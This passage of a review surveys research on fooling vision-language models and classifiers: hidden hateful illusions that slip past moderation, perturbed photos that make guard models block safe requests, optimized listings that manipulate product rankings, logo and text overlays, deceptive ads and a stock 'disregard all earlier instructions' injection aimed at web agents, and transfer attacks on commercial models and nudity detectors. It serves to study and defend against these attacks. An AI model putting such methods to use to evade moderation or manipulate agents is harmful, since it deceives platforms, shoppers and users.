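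The best of 38 ready-made models scored about 62%, and the best CLIP model scored 55.5%. These scores look worse than the models' accuracy on any single alteration. If a model recognised 85% of the photos under each alteration, with independent errors, it would recognise all three versions of only 61% of them (0.85³).

Models trained on the known alterations handled them very well. One, a vision transformer, recognised over 90% of the photos under each of the 19. Among the new alterations, training clearly helped this model with the coloured pattern and the triangles, but hardly at all with the photo inside a photo. A large network of an older type, trained on all 19 known alterations, did worse on the new ones than bigger models that had not been trained on any. Training on more alterations helped mainly when one of them resembled a new alteration. For instance, training on overlaid text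 helped with overlaid patterns.

A platform that retrains its classifier on known attacks can expect to stop those attacks, but not necessarily new ones. Larger models and more varied training images helped against a wider range of attacks.

Stimberg and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a model is trained on images with tiny computed changes, here of up to 4/255. It didn't improve accuracy on any of the three new alterations, so resistance to invisible changes doesn't carry over to visible ones.

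The best CLIP model's score rose to 87.6% when an answer counted as correct if the right group was among the model's top five. But there were only 16 groups. If the groups were types of violation, a platform that loosened its matching this way would flag every picture for five of them, giving its reviewers too many false positives to handle.

### Messages hidden in scenery

People have used image generators to hide messages in the arrangement of a scene, making pictures that look like a village or a forest up close but show a swastika from further away. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, tested whether moderation models detect such messages. They made 1,860 of these illusions by combining 62 hateful words, slogans and symbols with 30 kinds of scene.

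Three members of the research team then judged whether the message was there. They found it in 1,571 pictures, 1,031 straight away and 540 only after blurring or shrinking the picture. The judges knew which messages to look for, so somebody scrolling through a feed would probably miss more.

The researchers tested six moderation classifiers, four of them commercial services, and nine VLMs. They measured the share of pictures that each model flagged as hateful or unsafe, and also showed the models the same messages undisguised. The table gives some of the results. For the VLMs, the figures for hidden messages are averages over three yes-or-no questions, two of which included an instruction to look for hidden patterns.

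| Model | Words shown openly | Words hidden | Symbols shown openly | Symbols hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (public classifier) | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI's Omni | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o (VLM) | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 (VLM) | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |

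Q16 was the best of the six classifiers. The best VLM result came from LLaVA-Next, a public model, which flagged 10.2% of the hidden words and 9.0% of the hidden symbols when given a longer prompt with instructions to work through the picture step by step.

OpenAI's and Google's classifiers missed nearly all the hateful words even when the words were undisguised, so their failure on the illusions shows little about the effect of hiding. For Q16 and the VLMs, the drop in detection from undisguised messages to illusions is better evidence of that effect. GPT-4o scored perfectly on the undisguised messages because the researchers had used it to choose them, dropping any it didn't consider hateful.

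All nine VLMs are now old, so the results don't show how current models would perform. The VLMs also missed content that wasn't hateful. When the researchers hid single digits in pictures and asked the VLMs what they could see, each found the digit less than 10% of the time.

The reason seems to be how the models turn a picture into an embedding. CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe the most obvious thing in a picture. Qu and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of the illusions grouped together by scene, whatever the hidden message was. Two forests hiding different slogans were closer together than a forest and a desert hiding the same slogan. A system that compares an illusion with the description of a banned symbol is therefore unlikely to find a match.

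Blurring the picture and then strengthening its contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. But these rates cover only hateful pictures, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

The researchers also trained a version of CLIP on illusions, half hateful and half with harmless content such as chairs and apples. It was right 93.8% of the time. It wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless illusions, a rate calculated from the published figures. That error rate may be acceptable for a filter that picks out pictures for human review, but not for one that removes posts by itself.

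These pictures show that an image can evade a moderation model without being optimized against that model. The method is probably less attractive to advertisers than to propagandists, because an offer that customers struggle to make out won't sell much.

### Making safe pictures look unsafe

Most of this research concerns harmful content that passes as harmless, but *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse, in which harmless content is flagged as harmful. The attacks target guard models, which check a user's picture and request before another AI system may answer. If the guard model labels the input "unsafe", the service refuses the request and may name a type of violation.

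In the scenario, an attacker takes ordinary photos, alters them slightly and puts them on image-sharing sites or social media. Other people download the photos and upload them to a service such as a picture editor. The guard blocks the photos, although neither the photos nor the requests break any rule. If this happens often, people stop trusting the service, or its operators may switch the guard off.

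The attacker doesn't know what users will ask. One method adjusts the photo until the guard model returns "unsafe" for a set of practice questions. Against Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, it worked 96.5% of the time on the practice questions, but only 68.7% of the time on realistic requests outside that set. Another method moves the photo's embedding towards that of a single unsafe picture. This needs no practice questions, but the altered photo also picks up incidental features of that picture, such as its colours and textures.

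Shi and colleagues instead moved the photo towards many unsafe pictures at once. Let u be the embedding of the altered photo and z₁ to z_N the embeddings of N unsafe pictures. One part of their objective is to make

S = −log[(e^(cos(u, z₁)/τ) + … + e^(cos(u, z_N)/τ)) / N]

as small as possible. The value falls as u becomes more similar to the unsafe pictures, and the setting τ decides how much the nearest ones dominate. If τ is 0.1, for example, a picture with a similarity of 0.9 pulls about 55 times as strongly as one with a similarity of 0.5. The photo drifts towards whichever kind of unsafe content is easiest to reach, while the other pictures keep it from copying just one.

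The other part of the objective is

D = −log P(unsafe),

where P(unsafe) is the probability that the guard answers "unsafe" to a practice question. The attack minimises D + λS, with λ setting the balance between the two. S gives the photo features that the guard associates with unsafe content, and D checks that those features really change the verdict.

The attack worked 38% of the time with one unsafe picture, 82% with 50, and 85% with 100. Using more than ten practice questions barely raised the success rate.

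The researchers tested four guards: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. They took 100 everyday photos from each of two public collections, kept those that Llama Guard classified as safe, and had a language model write ten realistic requests for each photo. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the guards rejected between 70.4% and 80.6% of the requests, depending on the guard and the collection. Doubling the limit to 16/255 raised these rates by only about five points, to between 75.6% and 85.9%.

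Without the alterations, the guards rejected at most 0.4% of the requests, which shows that the alterations caused the rejections. The 0.4% isn't a normal error rate, because the researchers had removed requests that set off a false alarm with the original photo.

An attacker could also choose which violation the classifier reported. When the researchers used only violent pictures as the unsafe examples, Llama Guard labelled 80.6% of the altered cases as violent crimes. When they used pictures of sex-related crimes, it labelled 79.8% as sex-related crimes.

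The paper describes the changes as imperceptible and supports this with sample pictures and a computed measure of visual difference, but it reports no test with viewers.

Three simple defences made the attack on Llama Guard less successful but didn't stop it. At 8/255, the success rate was 78.4% without a defence. Saving the photo as a compressed JPEG lowered it to 71.2%, blurring to 67.0% and averaging neighbouring pixels to 61.4%. The attacker in this test didn't prepare for the defences, and the researchers didn't report how the same processing affects the guard's ability to catch unsafe pictures.

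Using a different guard was a far more effective defense. A photo altered to fool one guard fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, because the guards turn pictures into embeddings differently. An attacker needs full access to the guard that the service uses. Anyone can download the four guards in the study, but an attacker would also have to know which one a service had chosen.

### How a false alarm could silence a competitor

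Shi and colleagues name a competing service as a possible attacker. Weak transfer helps such an attacker because the service could spread photos that its rival's guard rejects but its own guard still accepts, so its own customers could use them without trouble.

An attack on online shops and their ads would work slightly differently. Small shops often use the same supplier's product photos. Without accessing any shop's account, an attacker could post copies of these photos online, altered so that the platform's model classifies them as sexual content, and wait for shops to use them. When a shop uploads one, the platform rejects its ad and perhaps records a violation. The shop owner sees an ordinary photo of a shoe and doesn't know what to change.

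Whether the attack works depends mostly on which model the platform uses. Suppose 50 shops use the altered photo. If the attacker prepared it for the platform's model and it works 80% of the time, 40 shops get a false alarm. If the platform uses a different model and the study's transfer rates apply, at most two do. The attacker also can't easily target one shop, unless that shop is the only one likely to use the photo.

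Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can target a chosen user without changing anything that user uploads. In their demonstration, Jerry posts an altered picture on Facebook, which appears next to a harmless post by another user, Tom. The ad blocker then mistakes Tom's post for an ad and hides it. The detector uses the entire screenshot to locate ads, so Jerry's pixels can affect how it classifies Tom's part of the page.

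That attack applies more to ad blockers than to ad review. An ad blocker processes a page containing many people's content, while a platform can check each upload separately. A review model would be exposed in the same way only if it checked several advertisers' material in one image, such as a screenshot of a marketplace page.

The experiments also leave out the ways platforms correct false alarms. A human reviewer will recognize the shoe and can restore the ad. The attack does more harm if software also handles the appeal, particularly if it uses the same model.

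### One model and a whole review

These experiments all tested models in isolation. They showed that the models were vulnerable to an attacker with a given amount of access, but a real ad also has to pass checks of its landing page, account and payment details. None of the five studies measured how many scam ads these other checks stop. Evtimov and colleagues found that image changes worked about 98% of the time with full access and about 15% of the time with only public vision models. If the other checks stopped 60% of scam ads regardless of the picture, a figure invented for illustration, these attacks would get about 39% and 6% of the ads through, respectively.

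None of them caught an advertiser using a computed pixel attack either. Google's obfuscations and the hateful illusions are the two kinds of image with a reported link to real use, and people can make both without knowing anything about the model.

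## Laboratory attacks on product search and shopping agents

Researchers have also attacked the models that decide which products shoppers see. Early experiments used recommender systems, which suggest products before a shopper searches. Some of these systems considered product photos, which the sellers supplied. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) describes how a seller could alter a photo, imperceptibly to people, until the system predicted a higher relevance score for the product.

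Liu and Larson published two attacks of this type in 2021. According to *VENOMREC* (2026), a later study of product promotion, one alters a product's photo to raise the product's predicted score across all users. The other moves the photo's embedding towards that of a "hook", a product that the system already shows to many people. If a recommender scores a product as u · v, where u represents the shopper and v the product, an embedding halfway between a slow seller's and a bestseller's gets a score halfway between theirs for every shopper.

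*Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes CrossFire, a method that alters a photo to move its embedding towards a phrase. CrossFire first has an image generator draw the phrase, because pictures' embeddings tend to lie closer to those of other pictures than to those of text. A generated picture of a tiger had a similarity of 0.67 to a real photo of a tiger, compared with 0.29 for the words "A huge tiger". In one test, ordinary photos were altered by up to 16/255 and given to a system that generates new pictures from existing ones. For one collection of photos, 98% of the results were tigers.

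In CrossFire's advertising scenario, an attacker alters a photo of a blue car to match the phrase "This is iPhone". Someone who uses the photo to generate more pictures of blue cars gets a picture promoting the phone instead. The paper gives only one example of this, and it involves image generators rather than ad review or search. The tiger attack also worked 92% of the time when the system used a different encoder, the part that turns pictures into embeddings. But the attackers' encoder, ImageBind, was built from the same family of models as that one, so this may not have been a hard test of whether the attack transfers between encoders.

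### How a VLM ranks ten mops

A VLM can also rank products by reading the listings and writing out an order. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example with mops in *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*. The prompt tells the model to act as a recommendation assistant, then supplies ten photos, followed by each mop's name, brand, price and description. It ends with a shopper asking for a high-quality mop and a ranking of all ten. The model answered with a numbered list and a reason for each place. It put an O-Cedar mop first, citing the claim in the product's description that the mop removes over 99% of bacteria with just water.

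A catalogue of a million listings is too large for one prompt, so a faster system, often one that compares embeddings, has to narrow it to a short list before the VLM can rank the results. A seller who wants to manipulate the VLM must therefore get a listing onto the short list first.

The model produces the ranking one token at a time, like any other answer. The probability of a particular ranking is

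P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of the next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. An attacker wants the list to open with the target product's name. Suppose the name has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. The model then writes the full name in first place with a probability of about 17%. Most of the uncertainty is in the first token, because the rest of the name almost follows once the model has written the brand. Raising 0.2 to 0.6 increases the probability of the full name to 51%.

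### Changing the photo and the description in turn

Du and colleagues' attack, MGEO, changes both the photo and the description of one listing over several rounds. It searches for changes that maximize the probability of a ranking with the target product in first place.

Each round of the attack starts by adjusting a passage added to the end of the description, leaving the photo unchanged. The passage has to raise the probability of R and read naturally after the original text. The attack also penalizes words such as "top" and "recommend", which might reveal the passage's purpose.

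The attack then leaves the text alone and adjusts the photo in small steps to reduce

−log P(R) + λₛS + λₘM.

S is large if neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, so speckles raise it more than a gentle shift in colour does. M is the total size of the changes, with those on the product weighted more heavily than those in the background. The weights λₛ and λₘ set the trade-off between improving the product's rank and keeping the changes hard to see. The text step in the next round uses the altered photo, so the text and image changes can adapt to each other.

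These penalties replace the usual perturbation budget, so the attack may change a pixel a great deal if that improves the ranking enough.

The researchers collected Amazon listings in ten product categories, with 10 to 15 products in each. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on lists of ten products, using each product as the target in turn. For comparison, they had commercial AI models improve the listing's photo and text, as an ordinary seller might.

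| What changes in the listing | Average gain in rank |
|---|---|
| Photo and text, by MGEO | 2.25 places |
| Photo only | 1.30 places |
| Text only | 0.73 places |
| Photo and text, by commercial AI models | 0.30 places |

A product in a list of ten starts at 5.5 on average, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. MGEO achieved exactly half of that. (The paper describes 4.5 as the expected gain from random promotion, but random reshuffling would produce an average gain of zero.)

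Du and colleagues conclude that the photo and text changes reinforce each other, because together they gained 2.25 places, compared with 2.03 for the two separate gains combined. That difference of 0.22 places is small for a test with at most 150 products and no reported margin of error. The comparison with the commercial models is more convincing. Those models wrote better prose and made cleaner pictures but barely affected the ranking, because their instructions included no measure of what the ranker responded to.

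The attack's text is less fluent than it is supposed to be. Its passage for a children's basketball, which rose from third place to first, includes the words "crafted with for young athletes". A shopper might take this for a bad translation, which is common in online shops.

Making the photo changes less visible also reduced how far products rose in the ranking. When the researchers doubled both penalties, the average gain fell from 2.25 places to 1.53. Without the penalty on the size of the changes, it rose to 2.72, but the distortions became conspicuous. Some products moved up after slight changes, while others rose only with obvious damage to the photo. One of the latter went from last place to first, but the researchers count it as a failure because anybody could see the alteration.

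Removing both penalties produced a gain of only 2.29 places. Du and colleagues suspect that the attack had become too specialised. It had prepared the model to start its answer with the product's name, and failed when the model wrote an introduction first.

MGEO assumes white-box access to the ranking model. The researchers acknowledge that a real seller wouldn't have this access and would need to use a similar public model instead, but they didn't test whether the altered listings transfer to another model. The attack also uses a fixed shopper request and a fixed set of nine competing listings, whereas in a real shop both vary from one search to the next.

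Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, had VLMs choose products from pictures of shop shelves and found that the choice depended partly on a product's position and letter label. An alteration that gets a product chosen in one arrangement may therefore not work in another.

### Agents that buy the wrong product

A shopping agent is a model that controls a web browser and buys things for its user. Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, built a simulated store to test two of them. The agent takes a screenshot, and a VLM reads the screenshot and a command such as "buy a sweater", then chooses where to click. Software carries out the click. This repeats until the agent buys something or runs out of steps.

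The attacker changes the pixel values of one product photo by up to 16/255 so that the agent mistakes the product for the one the user wants. Two of the attacks, BIM and PGD, calculate the changes from the VLM's own weights. They differ only in their starting point, which is the original photo for BIM and a randomly altered copy for PGD. The third attack instead uses four public CLIP encoders to move the photo's embedding as far as possible from its original position, without aiming at any particular product. Each figure in the table comes from 630 trials.

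| Attack | LLaVA-v1.5-7B fails to buy the right product | Qwen2.5-VL-7B fails to buy the right product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| BIM | 52.6% | 6.5% |
| PGD | 53.8% | 7.7% |
| CLIP-based | 66.9% | 15.5% |

Paredes La Torre calls the figures in the last three rows attack success rates and defines success as a purchase of the attacker's product. But the rates are 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so they also include mistakes that the agents make without any attack. Compared with the first row, the attacks raised these rates by 43 to 57 percentage points for LLaVA and 5 to 14 for Qwen.

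BIM and PGD had nearly the same effect, which suggests that the random start made little difference. Paredes La Torre attributes the gap between the two models to their architecture but does not identify the feature responsible. For the CLIP-based attack, the gap is probably due to LLaVA's image encoder, which its developers took from CLIP and which is one of the four encoders that the attack used. The attacker therefore had a copy of part of the target, much like the attackers who had the public object detector in Facebook's experiments with hateful memes.

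That doesn't explain why Qwen also withstood the two attacks that used its own weights. Those attacks may just have been weak. An attacker with full access to Qwen could also run the CLIP-based attack, and so could reach a rate of at least 15.5%. The 7.7% rate is therefore not the most such an attacker could achieve, and a better attack might do considerably more damage.

Both models are small and well behind current ones. LLaVA-v1.5-7B dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from early 2025, and each has about seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The percentages can't be applied to the agents people use in late 2026. Some later experiments use newer models, such as Qwen3-VL-8B in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), or test product recommendations by commercial assistants, as in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

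Qwen2.5-VL-7B is also the model that MGEO manipulated, so the same model can look robust in one test and vulnerable in another. In the simulated store, the attack had to make the agent confuse two kinds of product, whereas in the ranking test all ten products were mops, and a slight change of preference was enough to reorder them. The web shop in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* likewise shows five products that all fit the user's request, without prices, so no choice is plainly wrong. A user would have trouble noticing such an attack, since the agent still returns a suitable product, such as a black T-shirt.

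In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a merchant alters a product image so that shopping agents buy the product even though it doesn't meet the user's conditions, such as a price limit. The merchant computes the image using public models, without access to the agent's own model, but must know how the page will look on the agent's screen. The paper therefore presents its results as a controlled benchmark, not as evidence about live shops.

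### Words and logos inside the picture

Typographic attacks put misleading words in a picture and don't require any calculation about pixels. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues first described them after sticking handwritten labels on objects. CLIP classified each object as whatever was written on its label. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) later created SCAM, a large dataset of such pictures. *Not What You Asked For* reports that misleading words reduced accuracy by 26% on average across 99 models.

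The training data seems to be the cause. Captions on the web often repeat the words visible in a picture, so a model can match many pictures to their captions by recognizing those words. *Dyslexify* traces the effect to particular components in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder, which detect text and pass that information to the encoder's summary of the whole picture.

Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, showed that text added to a photo can mislead a model without naming the wrong answer, and that graphics without words may work too. Logos and other graphics are common in web pictures, and models learn to associate them with whatever often appears nearby. The researchers collected about 87,000 pieces of text and graphics from a public set of captioned web images. They pasted these onto photos, each at about a tenth of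 the photo's size, and recorded which ones changed a model's answer.

Some effective additions were misspellings, such as "senors" for a model that had to recognise senior citizens. Others were logos containing a related word, such as "Japan Cloud" for a model that had to guess the country. Graphics without text also worked. Red and white designs pushed the answer towards Japan, and brown logos made models more likely to report brown hair.

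A pasted logo might fool a model simply by covering something important. To rule this out, the researchers covered the same spot with a blank patch and kept only the photos that the model still classified correctly. On these photos, single additions fooled the model in up to 90% of cases, and combinations of text and graphics did so in nearly 100%. Additions chosen for one model remained up to 90% effective on another, although they worked less well on SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but has a different training objective.

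Larger CLIP models were more vulnerable to added text, probably because they read better. Describing the additions in the prompt lowered the success rate by at most 15%.

These results are all best cases from tests on faces, aircraft and countries. Qraitem and colleagues didn't test product search, where the model has to compare many listings and usually has a written title as well. Even so, a seller who adds a famous brand's logo to the photo of a plain shoe might benefit without knowing which model the shop uses, because the attacks had a high transfer rate. A pixel pattern computed for one model often fails on another, but many models have learned the same associations from similar web pictures.

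### When the words are true

Sensitivity to words in images can also improve a search engine. Jenq and Shen (2025), in *Turning Adversaries into Allies*, printed each product's real title across its photo before computing the embedding. They tested this on data from a large online marketplace. Each query consisted of a product's photo and title and had one correct match in the catalogue. The table shows how often the correct product ranked first when the system used only the pictures.

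| Model | Sneakers, plain photo | Sneakers, title on photo | Handbags, plain photo | Handbags, title on photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21.9% | 27.9% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| Perception Encoder | 52.7% | 71.8% | 8.7% | 18.2% |
| SigLIP | 45.5% | 75.2% | 12.5% | 29.1% |
| DINOv2 (trained without text) | 3.6% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

The titles made almost no difference to DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. The other three models, which had learned to match pictures with words, all improved. Larger lettering generally helped more.

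Printing a product's title on its photo helps much less if the search engine also processes the title as text. SigLIP found the right sneaker 76.8% of the time with a plain photo and a separate title, and 80.1% when the title was also printed on the photo. The printed words mainly supply information that a picture-only search lacks.

In this experiment, the search system adds the titles to both the queries and the listings, and shoppers never see them. A seller who prints a title on a photo changes only the listing, and shoppers can see the title. In both cases, the model responds to the words but cannot check whether they are true. Printing "Nike" on a photo of a Nike shoe helps shoppers find what they want, but printing it on a photo of another shoe is a typographic attack.

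Sellers already cover their photos with words for ordinary commercial reasons. *Text-Guided Visual Representation Learning for Robust Multimodal E-Commerce Recommendation* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes listings that look like posters, with price tags, coupons and sale banners. The researchers, from the Chinese retailer JD.com and Tsinghua University, found that such decoration distorts embeddings. A system may then treat two products as similar because both are on sale.

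Guo and colleagues added badges such as "HOT" and "Free Shipping" to clean Amazon photos and replaced many of the backgrounds. With the heaviest decoration, an existing system that recommends related products placed the right product in its top ten 44.3% of the time, down from 46.1% with the clean photos. The drop was small, partly because the system also used each product's title, brand and category. Cropping the edges of JD.com's photos, where many badges are, hardly helped and also removed useful parts of the picture.

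Optimisation and manipulation are hard to separate in such cases. Shops let sellers choose flattering photos and write persuasive descriptions, and some sellers will now test which versions a model prefers. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) automates part of this. Software repeatedly revises the instructions for editing a product photo. The edits are meant to make the product more appealing without changing the product itself, and they need not add anything false or hidden. A VLM acting as a shopping agent chooses between two products.

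A false brand name is easy to condemn because it would mislead a person as well as a model. MGEO's photo changes are harder to classify because they make no false claim about the product but serve no purpose for a human shopper. A platform could reasonably prohibit changes that a seller would have no reason to make if only people saw the listing. That rule would cover invisible pixel patterns, but not a brighter photo that both people and models prefer.

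### Ads aimed at the agent

An advertiser can also reach an agent through an ordinary ad slot, without listing a product in the shop. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the wording of an ad could make web agents click on it. The agents were VLMs that received screenshots, a structured text version of the page, or both. The attacker knew nothing about the agent or the user's task and could supply only static content, as on a normal advertising platform. The researchers didn't manipulate any images.

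Wang and colleagues tested an ad that claimed to be blocking content the agent needed. It offered a button to close the ad, but the button was its link. They compared this wording with others, including a prompt injection, on 72 web tasks. A prompt injection is text planted in content so that a language model takes it as an instruction.

| What the ad says | GPT-4o clicks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicks |
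|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coffee advertising | 0% | 0% |
| An order to disregard all earlier instructions | 0% | 0% |
| A virus warning | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| A claim that the ad is blocking the task | 93.5% | 66.7% |

Neither model clicked on the ad with explicit commands, but both often clicked when clicking seemed to be part of the user's task. An ad that took up 4% of the screen worked much less often than one that took up 8% (38% against 94% in one setting). Banner ads worked 77% of the time and sidebar ads 81%. On a different set of tasks, UI-TARS, a small model trained specifically to operate computers, clicked only 22% to 24% of the time.

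Warnings in the agent's prompt did little. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to interact with ads, it still clicked more than 92% of the time. The rate fell to 57% only when the user's request included a warning about the false close button, which the user would have to know about in advance. These models are old, and newer agents may handle such ads better.

No advertising network took part in the AdInject tests, although the paper calls it a real-world attack. The researchers used a program to insert the ads into pages as the browser loaded them. On a real network, the ad would first have to pass review, where a reviewer or a language model could read the plain text of its false close button.

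The researchers counted clicks but didn't test what a malicious page could do to the agent afterwards. Users might not notice that the agent had clicked the deceptive ad, because GPT-4o completed the original task 46% of the time with the ad on the page, about as often as without it.

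## Attacks tried on commercial models and services

Researchers can attack a commercial service without knowing how its model works if they can upload pictures and see the results. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked SnapShop, the image search of the Chinese retailer JD.com, this way. SnapShop returns the 50 products that look most similar to a shopper's photo.

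### Reordering JD.com's search results

The researchers altered the photo a shopper searches with, not a seller's listing. In their scenario, a dishonest seller puts altered product pictures on a web page, and shoppers who search with them get results ordered to favour the seller over close competitors.

The attack scores an order by looking at pairs of products:

τ = (pairs in the desired order − all other pairs) / (all pairs).

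Five products form ten pairs. If eight pairs are in the desired order and two are not, τ is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. A pair also counts as wrong if either product has dropped out of the 50 results. The software tries slightly different versions of the photo, estimates from the returned lists which changes raise τ, and changes the photo further in that direction.

In one search for traditional Chinese clothing, the researchers tried to keep the first result in place and reverse the order of the next four. They succeeded after 200 uploads, which took about three minutes, without changing any pixel value by more than 1/255. The products' similarity scores were close enough that small shifts reordered them. The fifth-place product's score rose from 0.570 to 0.590, while the second-place product's fell from 0.634 to 0.572.

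Most attempts were less successful. With ten products, a random desired order and 100 uploads per attempt, the average τ was 0.19, meaning about 59% of pairs were in the desired order, compared with 50% by chance. With 25 products, the share was 52%. Microsoft's Bing Visual Search was less sensitive to tiny changes, but with a budget of 8/255 the attack put 73% of pairs in the desired order for five products.

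Raising the perturbation budget to 16/255 didn't help on SnapShop, where nearly all the chosen products disappeared from the results. The attack also failed when many listings had identical similarity scores, as in a search for a popular textbook.

The successful example took 200 searches, and JD.com allowed free users 500 a day. Advertisers can't experiment this freely with ad review.

### Aiming at several public models at once

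A transfer attack requires less experimenting because the attacker calculates it on public models and may need to upload the result only once. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a May 2026 paper from ETH Zurich, tested such attacks on six VLMs: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Grok 4.2. Some of their developers have since released newer models.

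The attacker first chooses a target, which is a picture or phrase that the model should perceive in place of the real picture. Let x₀ be the original picture, t the target and f₁ to fₖ several public CLIP encoders. The attack looks for an altered picture x that makes

cos(f₁(x), f₁(t)) + cos(f₂(x), f₂(t)) + … + cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(t))

as large as possible, while no pixel value differs from the original by more than the perturbation budget, usually 8/255.

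Adding the similarity scores from several encoders makes the attack less dependent on the quirks of any one. Suppose one alteration reaches a similarity of 0.9 with the first encoder but only 0.3 with two others, for a total of 1.5, while another reaches 0.6 with all three, for a total of 1.8. The attack selects the second because its total is higher. That alteration probably relies on features the encoders have in common, which an unknown commercial model is more likely to respond to as well. The researchers also varied the picture slightly during the calculation, which makes the result less dependent on exact pixel positions.

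This technique dates from 2016. The researchers chose an old method to show how little skill the attack requires, so a better method could do more damage.

These transfers succeeded far more often than transfers between guard models in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, who computed each photo on a single guard model. Using several encoders may explain part of the difference, but the models and goals also differed.

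The Zurich researchers think their alterations transfer because they contain real visual features of the target. In one test, they started from random pixels and changed the image to match a phrase about a celebrity smoking more closely. The result showed a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words.

This attack makes a model mistake one picture for another, the target, and answer as it normally would for the target. Training the model to refuse harmful requests or ignore planted instructions therefore doesn't help. But the attacker can only get answers that the model would give for the target. A picture of an e-cigarette might pass for a pen, but a model that also reads the landing page could still find e-cigarettes for sale there.

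### Watches and a shopping agent

In one test, the researchers showed the models pictures of a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock, and every model recommended the Casio. The researchers then altered the picture of the $50 watch to bring its embedding closer to that of a $10,000 Rolex, and every model recommended the $50 watch. This attack needed only public encoders, whereas the laboratory attack *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization* needed full access to the ranking model.

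A second test used ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. The researchers took a screenshot of Amazon's search results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's image with a picture of a candy watch, altered so that it would look like an Apple Watch to the model. Atlas recommended the candy watch and described it as "more premium" than the others. The researchers didn't put a listing on Amazon, and Atlas only gave a recommendation.

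The same method can make a competitor's product look worse to the models. All six models initially preferred a $400 Apple Watch to a $280 Samsung watch. The researchers then altered the Apple Watch's picture to look more like a toy candy watch to the models, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. Most of the models switched to the Samsung, though a caption in the paper says that all of them did. In a real shop, the competitor chooses that picture, so an attacker would first have to get the altered copy into the competitor's listing.

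These demonstrations used a few images that the researchers selected by hand, so they don't provide success rates. They show that one altered picture can fool several commercial models, but a seller who tried this with a different product might fail. The watch comparisons were also simpler than real shopping, where a listing has a title, a price and reviews as well as a picture.

The researchers did measure rates in some tests outside shopping, and these varied widely between models. They altered eight photos of historical events towards the phrase "fake news" and asked each model about each photo five times. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%.

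### A hundred images and two nudity detectors

To test content moderation, the researchers made ten altered versions of each of ten explicit photos. Two commercial nudity detectors, NSFW Check and Nyckel, had flagged all the originals, with average confidence of 99.5% and 98.4% respectively. Both classified all 100 altered images as neutral, with average confidence of 91.8% and 90.7%.

A stricter threshold would be a poor remedy. If a detector rates an image 92% likely to be neutral, a platform could catch it only by flagging every image rated at least about 8% likely to contain nudity, which would probably include many swimwear ads.

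The researchers also tested three commercial image generators, which rejected all the original photos. The generators accepted between 70% and 100% of requests with the altered versions, depending on the generator and the type of target. Unlike ad review, their safety checks determine whether a picture may be used to make a new one.

The 100 altered images came from only ten photos, so they are not 100 independent tests. If the attack's success depends mainly on the original photo, a detector that catches one altered photo in four would still miss all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). The true detection rate could therefore be well above zero, though these detectors clearly have a serious weakness.

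In 2020, Facebook's researchers had much less success when they used only public vision models to attack hateful-meme classifiers. Today's commercial detectors may have more in common with the public CLIP encoders, but their designs are secret. Nudity is also easier to separate from the surrounding words than a meme's hatefulness is.

### Text, long answers and visible patterns

Prominent text in a picture makes the attack harder, probably because VLMs are good at reading. The researchers had to raise the budget from 8/255 to 32/255, or about 13% of the brightness range, for photos of medicine packages. With that budget, they altered a photo of an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects to make the models mistake it for a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models said in every attempt that the product was safe during pregnancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and gave a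 warning.

The attack had similar trouble with screenshots of news articles. It failed against every model when the researchers altered only the photo in an article. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, including the letters, but failed when they asked the model what the text said.

This limitation matters for advertising because many ads carry a brand name, a price or a slogan. An advertiser would have to accept a more visible distortion or remove the words, which may be needed to sell the product. A platform can also extract the words and give them to the model separately, as the moderation prompt in *VModA* does, so that the text reaches the model intact even if the picture misleads it. This helps most when the words reveal the violation, and less when they don't identify the product, as in "Sale ends Sunday".

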